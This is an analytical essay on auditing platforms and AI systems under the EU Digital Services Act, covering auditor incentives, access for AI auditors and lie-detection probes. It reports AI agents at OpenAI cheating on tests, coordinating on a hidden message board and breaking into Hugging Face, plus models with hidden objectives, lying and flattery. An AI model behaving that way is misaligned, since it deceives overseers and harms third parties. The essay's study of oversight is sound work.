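BDO's overall negative opinion doesn't seem to fit the European Commission's rules, which reserve that opinion for platforms with at least one negative conclusion. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram had the same problem with investigations and gave no overall opinion. BDO at least avoided giving the platform a favourable grade after an audit that had skipped the most important questions.

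X received the same overall grade in 2024 and 2025, but for different reasons. FTI found failures in 2024, while BDO left ten provisions untested in 2025. X (2025) replied that the grade would otherwise have been "positive with comments" and pointed out that BDO had recommended no measures.

### What the change of auditor shows

X's grade on protecting minors improved from negative under FTI to favourable under BDO, even though X had declined FTI's recommendations on the subject. X may have strengthened its protections in the meantime, but the new auditor may also have applied an easier test.

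The audits also differed on the DSA's requirement that platforms suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. X's management told BDO that this duty had not arisen in the ten months of the audit, and BDO checked only the written procedure. A year earlier, FTI had found that X complied with the duty but published too little detail about the resulting suspensions. X may have begun to classify such cases as breaches of its own rules instead. An auditor could have tested that by examining a sample of suspended accounts.

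None of this means that BDO bent its judgement to please X. A company can choose between honest firms that use different methods, and BDO's membership of the European Contact Group made its approach fairly predictable. The DSA's independence rules target conflicts of interest such as side contracts and contingent fees, and BDO states that it met the rules, but they do not stop a platform from choosing the firm whose method suits it best. X may also have had an ordinary reason to switch, such as price, but the public cannot check what it paid because the contract was withheld from the published report. BDO disclaims responsibility for its work to anyone but X, as far as the law allows.

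A tougher auditor isn't necessarily more accurate. FTI, the auditor that was hardest on X, concluded that X's advertising database contained the information the DSA requires. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, partly because the database lacked essential data and was hard to access. If the Commission is right, FTI was too lenient about the database.

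### Results across all the platforms

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) lets readers compare the first two rounds of audits. KPMG carries out DSA audits, so it has an interest in how they look, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Overall negative | 16 | 19 |
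| Overall positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Negative conclusions on individual obligations | 11% | 6% |

Auditors do give negative reports to the platforms that pay them, and they rarely seem to lose the client as a result. Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, according to Albert. At least 14 of the 16 services that received an overall negative result in 2024 therefore kept the same firm. Wikipedia also kept its auditor, which gave it no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of negative conclusions of any service in 2025.

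The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% could mean that platforms improved or that auditors became more lenient. KPMG found that negative conclusions about recommendation systems disappeared, while those about whether platforms told people what had happened to their reports of illegal content rose from 15% to 43%. Leniency alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

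The auditors' record on systemic risk is less reassuring. In 2024 FTI was the only auditor to give any negative conclusion on risk assessment or mitigation. Albert found that the others mostly checked whether platforms had a documented process. For instance, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment before launch, but did not say whether any particular launch had needed one. An auditor would have to answer that question about the image editing that xAI built into X in December 2025.

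By the second round, auditors other than FTI were also willing to fail a platform on systemic risk. Auditors gave negative conclusions on risk mitigation for 9% of the services and reached no conclusion for 17%.

The third round of Digital Services Act documents was due in late November 2026, and some had still not appeared by 1 December. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had kept FTI as its auditor after the first adverse finding, and FTI remained critical. However, Pornhub again refused to introduce the age checks across its site that FTI had recommended.

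### What an adverse report could cost the auditor

An example with invented numbers shows why reappointment matters. Suppose an audit firm earns a fee of 1 each year, and the platform rehires it with a probability of 0.9 after a favourable report and 0.4 after an adverse one.

An adverse report reduces the firm's expected fee next year from 0.9 to 0.4 of the annual fee. The full loss is larger, because each reappointment brings the chance of another. Under the DSA's ten-year limit, a firm that reaches its second year and then always reports favourably can expect about 6.1 annual fees over the remaining nine years. An adverse report in the first year cuts the probability of reaching the second by 0.5, so it costs the firm about 3.1 annual fees.

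The firm also has to consider the penalty it would face if someone exposed a falsely favourable report. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the penalty would have to be about 61 yearly fees to cancel out the incentive to write one. If the chance is 50%, about six yearly fees would be enough. Frequent checks can therefore deter false reports without very large fines.

The incentive looks much weaker with the actual retention figures than with the invented ones. If platforms rehire 14 of every 16 auditors who give an overall negative, and 90% of the rest, an overall negative in the first year costs the auditor only about 0.15 of a fee on average. But most platforms get an overall negative, so it carries little stigma. A negative conclusion on systemic risk may lose the auditor more. The only firm to give one in 2024 lost the client, though one case can't show how often that would happen.

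### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on changing how auditors are paid comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many polluting plants to commission yearly environmental audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different audit system at 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

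The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system. These plants were given a random auditor instead of choosing their own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and independent teams repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

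Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants.

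The trial shows that an auditor's incentives can greatly affect what it reports. It cannot cleanly separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because the treated plants got all three together.

The Gujarat case also applies only partly to platforms. A second team can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but there is no comparable number for whether X has adequately reduced the risk of synthetic sexual images. The company may also have changed a chatbot by the time a second team tests it a month later. Some parts of a platform audit are closer to the Gujarat case, such as checking how quickly the company answers reports of illegal content, or whether a preserved version of an image filter blocks a fixed set of requests.

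The starting points also differ, since Gujarat's auditors reported compliance almost everywhere, whereas most DSA audits contain at least one negative conclusion. The trial is a good reason to try similar reforms for platforms, but it is not a reason to expect an 80% fall in false reports, because there is no evidence that DSA auditors falsify results on anything like Gujarat's scale.

### Who chooses, who pays and who can replace a critic

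Independence is a matter of degree, and it depends on more than who pays.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor measures against |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | Largely the company's own standards |
| DSA audit | The company, within legal limits | The company | The law, using the company's benchmarks |
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | A legal limit |
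| Gujarat trial | Random assignment | A central fund | A legal limit |
| Public inspection | A public authority | The public or a levy | The law |

Pooling the fees would do little by itself. The auditor in the example above worries about losing the next contract, and it would still worry if it were paid from a common fund but X chose who got the work. Pooling becomes useful once somebody else chooses the auditor. The Commission already charges the largest platforms a yearly supervisory fee, so collecting the money should be feasible.

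If a regulator had assigned the auditor, X could not have replaced FTI with a firm whose approach it preferred. But there are few firms to assign. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, and all three belong to the group that advises withholding conclusions during investigations. Any of them would probably have reached no conclusion on X's compliance with the risk provisions. The Commission would also need to tell auditors when, if ever, an investigation excuses them from reaching a conclusion.

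Compulsory rotation would reduce what an auditor could lose by criticising the platform. With a two-year limit, an adverse report in the first year of the example would cost the auditor half a fee instead of 3.1 fees. The DSA's ten-year limit is too long to reduce the loss much. But rotation also discards what the auditor has learned about a complicated platform, and it would let a company get rid of a critic without attracting attention. A fixed term of perhaps four years, which neither side could end early without the regulator's consent, would partly avoid these problems. The auditor could criticise the platform in the first year knowing that it would still have the job in the second.

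Re-checking audits would help with both bias and incompetence. A second team could repeat a sample of the auditor's tests, as in Gujarat, and the proposed "auditor of auditors" could organise this. The Commission's investigations already serve as an occasional re-check, and its decision on X's advertising database showed that it disagreed with FTI. But when auditors withhold conclusions on everything under investigation, there are no audit conclusions to compare with the Commission's findings.

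### Pressure from the regulator

Giving a regulator more influence creates another risk, which X has already complained about. In 2022 Twitter, now X, settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator. The order required outside assessments of its privacy and security programme. Twitter hired Ernst & Young, which gave up the work in early 2023, a few months after Musk bought the company.

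That July, X asked a federal court to end or change the order. X accused the FTC of pressing Ernst & Young to find fault, and cited testimony from one of the firm's partners that he had felt pressured. The government denied that the FTC had tried to dictate the result, and a magistrate judge rejected X's request in November 2023.

X had an obvious interest in discrediting the assessment. Still, an auditor who expects trouble from the regulator after a favourable report is no more independent than one who expects to lose the client after an adverse one. A regulator that assigns auditors should therefore not interfere with their conclusions. It would also help to require auditors to record any attempt by the company or the regulator to influence them.

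### Making the company act on the findings

A platform can ignore even a fully independent auditor, as X's reply to FTI shows. However, the European Commission has accepted a plan from X to correct its transparency breaches, and says X must fully implement any recommendations from an outside auditor, who will assess the changes to its advertising database and researchers' access. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the EU's national regulators, judged the audit arrangements insufficient in its June 2026 opinion on the proposed measures.

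## How much access an auditor needs, and on whose terms

Even an auditor the company can't replace needs to see enough to reach a sound conclusion. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of AI models often get limited access, limited information and little time. They add that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate.

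*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can see inside a model can attack it more effectively, study how it arrives at an answer, and retrain it to look for abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. It also argues that auditors should see training methods, documentation and the developer's own test results. An experiment the next year seemed to support the case for deeper access. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and had teams look for it. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to the API did not.

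But the successful team had two advantages at once, and the other team might have caught up with more queries. A regulator deciding what to demand from SpaceX or Google would want to know how much difference each kind of help makes.

### Varying access, queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November. They simulated auditors with different amounts of access, data and compute. The lowest level of access gave the auditor only the model's final answer. The next level added the numerical score behind the answer, and later levels added the model's hidden layers one at a time. (Hidden layers are the stages between a neural network's input and output, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones.) Data was the number of queries the auditor could make, and compute was the size of the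 auditor's analysis tool, a small neural network called a probe.

The researchers trained each probe on cases where they knew the truth, then scored it on new cases. They ran every combination of resources 64 times. The results show whether, for example, a thousand extra queries can make up for a company's refusal to reveal a hidden layer.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
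|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Queries and a larger probe |
| Detect falsified answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access |
| Detect lies | Four open language models | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model | Access to one hidden layer |

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject.

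### Fairness gaps

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as the shares of men and women whose loans it would approve. When the probe was reasonably large, more queries reduced the average error of the auditor's estimate of this gap by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03.

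This makes sense because the gap is in the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. The difficulty is measuring it precisely. For example, a chatbot might tell 30% of women and 25% of men with the same symptoms to see a doctor. If the auditor asks 100 questions on behalf of each group, the margin of error on the five-point gap is about 12 points, so the auditor can't tell whether the gap is real. With 10,000 questions for each group, the margin shrinks to about 1.2 points. A company that refuses to open its model could still make this audit possible by allowing enough queries.

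### Falsified answers

The next task assumes a dishonest developer. When the auditor submits a query, the developer may return the model's genuine response to a similar input instead. For instance, the auditor might submit a woman's loan application that the model would reject, and receive the approval the model gave a similar man. The auditor has to work out which answers are honest.

Goyal and colleagues score the auditor by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the auditor's probe rates a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

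Auditors who saw only the final prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of how many queries they made or how large their probe was, because an approval looks the same for every applicant. Seeing the numerical score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and seeing the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it preserves details of the input that later layers lose.

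Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, though this includes auditors who had only one query per model. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but only for auditors who could see more than the model's prediction. A determined developer could also fake the hidden layers, but that would be harder than changing a prediction from yes to no, and an auditor could look for inconsistencies across many samples.

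An auditor of a public chatbot can repeat a question from an account the company doesn't recognise and compare the answers, an option the simulation left out.

### Lies

For the last task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models whose weights anyone can download: versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. In each conversation, a user asked whether a statement was true. The system prompt sometimes instructed the model to answer truthfully and sometimes to deceive. The probe had access to the question and reply but not the system prompt. A wrong reply counted as a lie only if the model otherwise answered that question correctly.

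Auditors did better with 100 conversations and access to one hidden layer (AUROC 0.92) than with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers (0.90). With 3,000 conversations and one layer, they reached 0.98. The first layer, the one nearest the output, raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

However, the results varied by model. Auditors who saw only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral, access to deeper layers kept improving the scores. A rule that required access to one layer because that was enough for Llama might therefore be too lenient for another model.

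The detectors also did badly on unfamiliar lies. With the most data and full access, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. Given one honest reply and one lie, a detector scoring 0.67 rates the honest reply as more suspicious about a third of the time. In one unfamiliar kind of lie, the model gave a different answer under pressure than it gave in neutral conditions. Detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on these lies, no better than guessing. Training detectors on more conversations often worsened their results on unfamiliar lies, and giving them access to more layers sometimes did too. The detectors may have learned to recognise when a model has been told to lie, rather than when it is lying.

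An auditor with all of Grok's weights therefore could not certify that Grok never lies. Using this method, the auditor could say at most that they had looked for certain kinds of lie and found few.

Even a good detector would raise many false alarms on a large platform. Suppose one reply in a thousand is a lie, and the detector catches 90% of lies but wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. Among a million replies, it would correctly flag 900 lies and wrongly flag about 50,000 honest replies. Someone would have to read the flagged conversations, most of them harmless, to find the bad ones.

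### How far the results carry

The classifiers in the fairness and falsification tasks were tiny. Each took five numbers as input and was trained on artificial data, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot. The lie detection task used four real language models with up to 72 billion weights, but none was a leading commercial model, and the task tested only one audit goal on conversations from a benchmark.

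Some of the figures may be too pessimistic, since a better method could get more out of the same access. Others may be too optimistic, because the trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs, and a real auditor couldn't know in advance which run to pick. The researchers also had answers they knew were lies. An auditor of a new model would have to create such examples first, and the fall to 0.67 suggests that the choice of examples matters a lot.

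The study is a poor basis for writing a specific number of queries or layers into law, but it gives regulators good reason to ask what an audit is for before deciding how deep the access should go. Casper and colleagues were right that black-box access is too little for some audits, though it is enough for others if the auditor can run enough queries.

### Matching the evidence to the question

Goyal and colleagues note that researchers could extend their method to deployment logs and internal documents, but they did not test the value of such records. When the developer also owns the platform, those records may matter more than the model's hidden layers.

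| Question about the chatbot | What the auditor mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Can a user get it to undress someone in a photograph? | An ordinary account |
| Does it give men and women different medical advice? | Many queries |
| How many teenagers received a dangerous answer last month? | Platform logs |
| How widely did X spread a harmful reply? | Platform logs |
| Did staff know about a fault before launch? | Internal documents and interviews |
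| Does the model conceal what it knows? | Model internals as well as ordinary tests |

Logs also make ordinary tests more informative, because only they can supply a random sample of what users type. Without them, the auditor has to invent the requests and may miss wording that gets past the chatbot's safeguards. Suppose an auditor tries 3,000 requests to undress people and the chatbot refuses them all. If those requests are a random sample from the logs, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1% (three divided by the number of tests). On a platform that receives a million such requests a month, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 images.

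### Protecting trade secrets

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI fear outside evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. The story relies on unnamed sources because the talks were private, but the fear is reasonable, since these evaluators may work for several competing developers.

Any level of access carries some risk of exposing a developer's secrets. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used API access alone to work out characteristics of a model, extract its training data or train another model to imitate it. Companies accept that risk from every paying customer, so secrecy is a weak reason to refuse an auditor the same access. It is a stronger reason to withhold weights, training methods and users' conversations.

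On-site inspection is the simplest safeguard. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their networks.

Reuters describes measures that go further. Employees of the AI company might watch the evaluators, who might also be temporarily barred from working for its competitors. Both measures would make leaks less likely, but an observer could also discourage an engineer from admitting that a launch went badly. A ban on working for two companies at once would shrink an already small pool of auditors.

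Secure computing lets an auditor use information without taking it away. In the lie detection experiment, the probe needed only the numbers from one hidden layer. A company could run the auditor's probe on its own machines and share the scores without releasing the weights. The auditor would then need some way to confirm that the machines had run the right model.

The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a company that can read them could train its model to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued in 2025 that outside evaluation of proprietary systems works only if both sides can keep their information private. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) have proposed cryptographic audits that reveal neither the data nor the model.

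Users' conversations need protection too, but auditors often don't need to know who wrote them. X could run an auditor's search across its logs and return the number of matches and a small sample, with names removed, for a person to read. To check that the search covered everything, the auditor could first hold a few hundred test conversations from accounts X didn't recognise, then see how many the search found.

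Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI model summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would then depend on that model's judgement, a problem investigators encountered at OpenAI last summer.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is one of the few whose terms of access are public. OpenAI had been testing how well its AI agents could hack. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents began looking for ways to cheat. Roughly 1,200 of them, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

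Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises trying to understand the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out what they could and couldn't examine.

They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation, and its planned remedies.

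OpenAI also set the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. They could not examine the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, or how the agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI covered both in its own technical report, which the investigators did not see before publication.

Within those limits, the investigators got more access when they asked for it. They were originally due to make one two-day visit, and they began with about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and thought) that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and raised the total to about 1,300 transcripts. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

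The investigators then checked how much of the relevant activity on the board their transcripts covered. They took 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of that activity. An auditor of X could run a similar check by picking harmful public replies at random and looking for each one in the company's incident records.

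The investigators could not run the main model, an internal research system that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would behave the same way again. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had argued that a full investigation requires the ability to run every model involved and might take weeks or months.

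Time was also a serious constraint. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading. Wijk and colleagues say the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI help. But the same OpenAI model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. More time, or a model from a different developer, would have reduced this problem.

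### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas their private report to the company had more than 100. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.

The investigators could tell readers whether the redactions mattered. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but it is far better than giving them no account of what is missing.

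Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. While drafting their report and negotiating redactions, they worried that harsh findings might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say this worry affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

The resulting report is unflattering to OpenAI, since it describes hundreds of the company's agents attacking another company. It provides good evidence about the seven questions but almost none about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which is what a customer or regulator would most want to know.

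### Employee-level access and its limits

Two outsiders tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents with three weeks of access to its code, documents and staff, and found several new weaknesses (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should have the same access as employees. Evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo points out that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this conclusion because it hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

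Anthropic has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access too. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, but the pilot programme looks much more restrictive than he promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the programme falls short, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

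Publication has been harder to agree on than access. Both companies said in September that outside evaluators should have editorial independence, but Reuters' sources say that in the negotiations both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. One person with knowledge of past dealings said that the information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. For instance, the amount of computing power behind a model is a commercial secret, but it may also help an evaluator judge how capable the model is.

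Companies also still choose their evaluators. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. At about the same time, Anthropic offered wide-ranging access to an institute that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic may have had good reasons for its choice, but a company that can turn down a public institute and pick an evaluator it prefers keeps much of the control that an independent audit is supposed to remove.

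The AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. It also calls for each company to admit several organisations with different expertise, and for evaluators to disclose what access they had and on what terms. Disclosure would place little burden on companies and would let readers see when an evaluation's scope was narrow, as they can with the Hugging Face report.

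At a company that owns both the model and the platform, "employee-level" access could still leave large gaps, because employees don't all see the same records. An engineer who trains Grok may never see X's complaint records, so an auditor with the same permissions might not either. The agreement would need to name the records the auditor can see for both the model and the platform, including conversation logs, complaints, and data on how far the platform spread the chatbot's replies.

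## Whether the audited system is the one people use

An auditor with generous access can still examine a different system from the one people use. The company may have left the chatbot out of the audit or changed it afterward.

### Grok's absence from X's risk reports

A DSA auditor judges whether a platform has identified its systemic risks, and starts from the risk assessment the platform writes each year. X has published three of these, and according to Vergnolle none of them assessed Grok.

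Grok's omission from the first report is easy to excuse, because X submitted that report in 2023 and SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) dates Grok's use within X from 2024. Its omission from the third is much harder to excuse, because that report covers July 2024 to June 2025, when people on X were already using Grok to generate text and images. In the third report, X (2025) lists the features it offers, including posts, Community Notes, Spaces and paid subscriptions, but not Grok. X also states that all products go through safety checks before launch.

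Leaving out Grok, X's own chatbot, affects the risk scores as well as the list of features. X estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, rates its safeguards, and multiplies the two results to get the remaining risk. It uses the number of user reports as a rough guide to how common a problem is. Without Grok, the calculation doesn't include the likelihood that the chatbot will produce an illegal image. Vergnolle notes that X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

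One of the new safeguards X listed was a link to StopNCII.org, a service that helps platforms find intimate images shared without consent. Like X's filters for child abuse material, it only recognises known pictures, so it would miss one that Grok had just made.

### Is Grok part of X?

The DSA requires a platform to assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok and found three variants of Grok. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed its risks.

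X's best counterargument would start from the scope it set for its report, which covers only the "designated service" of X Internet Unlimited Company, the provider of X in the EU. X could argue that Grok is a separate product with its own app and website, even though people can also use it on X. It could add that the term "related system" needs a limit, or X would have to assess every company that supplies it with software. It could also point out that a service is a platform under the DSA only if it spreads information to the public, which a private conversation with Grok doesn't do.

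This works well for Grok's own website and fairly well for private chats inside X, but not for the @grok account, whose replies are posts on X. If a reply contains an illegal image, X is spreading illegal content, whoever built the model. The Commission also indicated in October 2025 that the DSA could cover large AI models integrated into a designated service, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*.

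Even if Vergnolle is right, the DSA can reach AI tools built into a covered service but not similar tools outside it, as Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out. An audit of X could therefore clear the @grok account while the Grok website kept producing the same kind of images, as it did for a time in January 2026.

### The Commission's Grok investigation

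The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026 that should help settle the question. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, including the spread of manipulated sexual images. It is also examining whether X submitted a risk assessment to the Commission before launching Grok functions with a critical impact on X's risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

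That second question matters because X added image editing in December 2025, almost six months after the period covered by its third yearly report. Only an assessment before the launch could have warned the Commission in time.

Politis' *'X' Rated* reports that the Commission also extended a case opened in December 2023 to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. Grok may therefore affect what people see on X even if they never talk to it.

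The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle urged the Commission to define a "related system" and stop platforms from leaving out integrated services at will. The Commission appears not to have published preliminary findings by then, and the DSA sets no deadline for the investigation. In its case against the shopping platform Temu, the Commission took about nine months to reach preliminary findings and another ten to reach a decision, based on dates in PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). At that pace, it would have reached preliminary findings on Grok in October 2026 and would reach a decision in August 2027.

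A case against Meta suggests how the Commission might treat X's omission. On 3 December it preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and it separately criticised the company's safeguards. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults Meta for paying too little attention to particular tactics, such as AI-generated impersonations of public figures. Meta can still contest the findings, but if an inadequate assessment can break the law, omitting one should too, provided that X's duty to assess risks covers Grok.

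Auditors have not filled the gap in the meantime. BDO's 2025 audit of X reached no conclusion on risk assessment at all.

### ChatGPT's search function and its conversations

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which subjects OpenAI to the DSA's strictest duties, including yearly audits. It is less clear how much of ChatGPT those audits will cover.

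The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and returns results in any format. ChatGPT can do this, but it can also answer from what the model learned in training, without searching. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, uses Politico's reporting to explain the narrow reading. The DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for, even though misinformation could come up in that discussion too.

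Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission has designated only part of a platform before, when it included Snapchat's social networking but left out its messaging service. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search, who are only part of ChatGPT's European audience.

But the same article gives two reasons why the audit might cover more than search. The chat function could count as a related system, as Grok might at X. Even if it doesn't, OpenAI must assess the design of the service, which includes the model that writes the search answers. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* announces powers to investigate "any related system" where applicable, but doesn't specify whether chat is one. MLex reports that members of the European Parliament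 have asked whether search and chat are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps.

The broader reading makes more sense for an audit. A conversation can move from a web search to personal advice and back within a few messages, and the user may not notice. OpenAI also decides when ChatGPT searches, so under the narrow reading it could shrink the share of conversations open to audit by having the chatbot search less often.

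Some of the worst failures would also fall outside the narrow scope. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions in ordinary conversations that involved no search, so an auditor who sampled only answers with web links could have missed most of the problem.

Sources differ on when OpenAI's duties begin. PPC Land gives the end of December 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine give January 2027, and the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives "by January 2027". Under the legal text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. That would be 31 December 2026 if OpenAI received the decision on the day of the announcement, or early January if it received it a few days later.

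OpenAI's first risk assessment is due the same day, but the first audit will take longer. If that audit covers the first year of the new duties, as the first audit of X did, it will describe ChatGPT as it was in 2027.

### A special version for the test

Even a correctly scoped audit may test a different version from the one people use. A well-known example is Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Meta advertised a score that put one of them, Maverick, in second place on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

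Meta had entered an experimental version of its model, tuned for conversation, in LMArena's ranking, but released a different version for download. Meta disclosed this in its announcement, but many readers missed it. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and LMArena changed its rules. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it.

Meta also tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Testing that many can raise the best score by luck alone. If 27 equally good models each had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

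Outsiders could expose the Llama 4 discrepancy because Meta had published the released model's weights, which let anyone run it and compare. Nobody outside Google or OpenAI can do this with the current Gemini or ChatGPT.

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test, partly from the movement of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Engineers at West Virginia University helped uncover the fraud by measuring exhaust during normal driving. American regulators made it public in September 2015.

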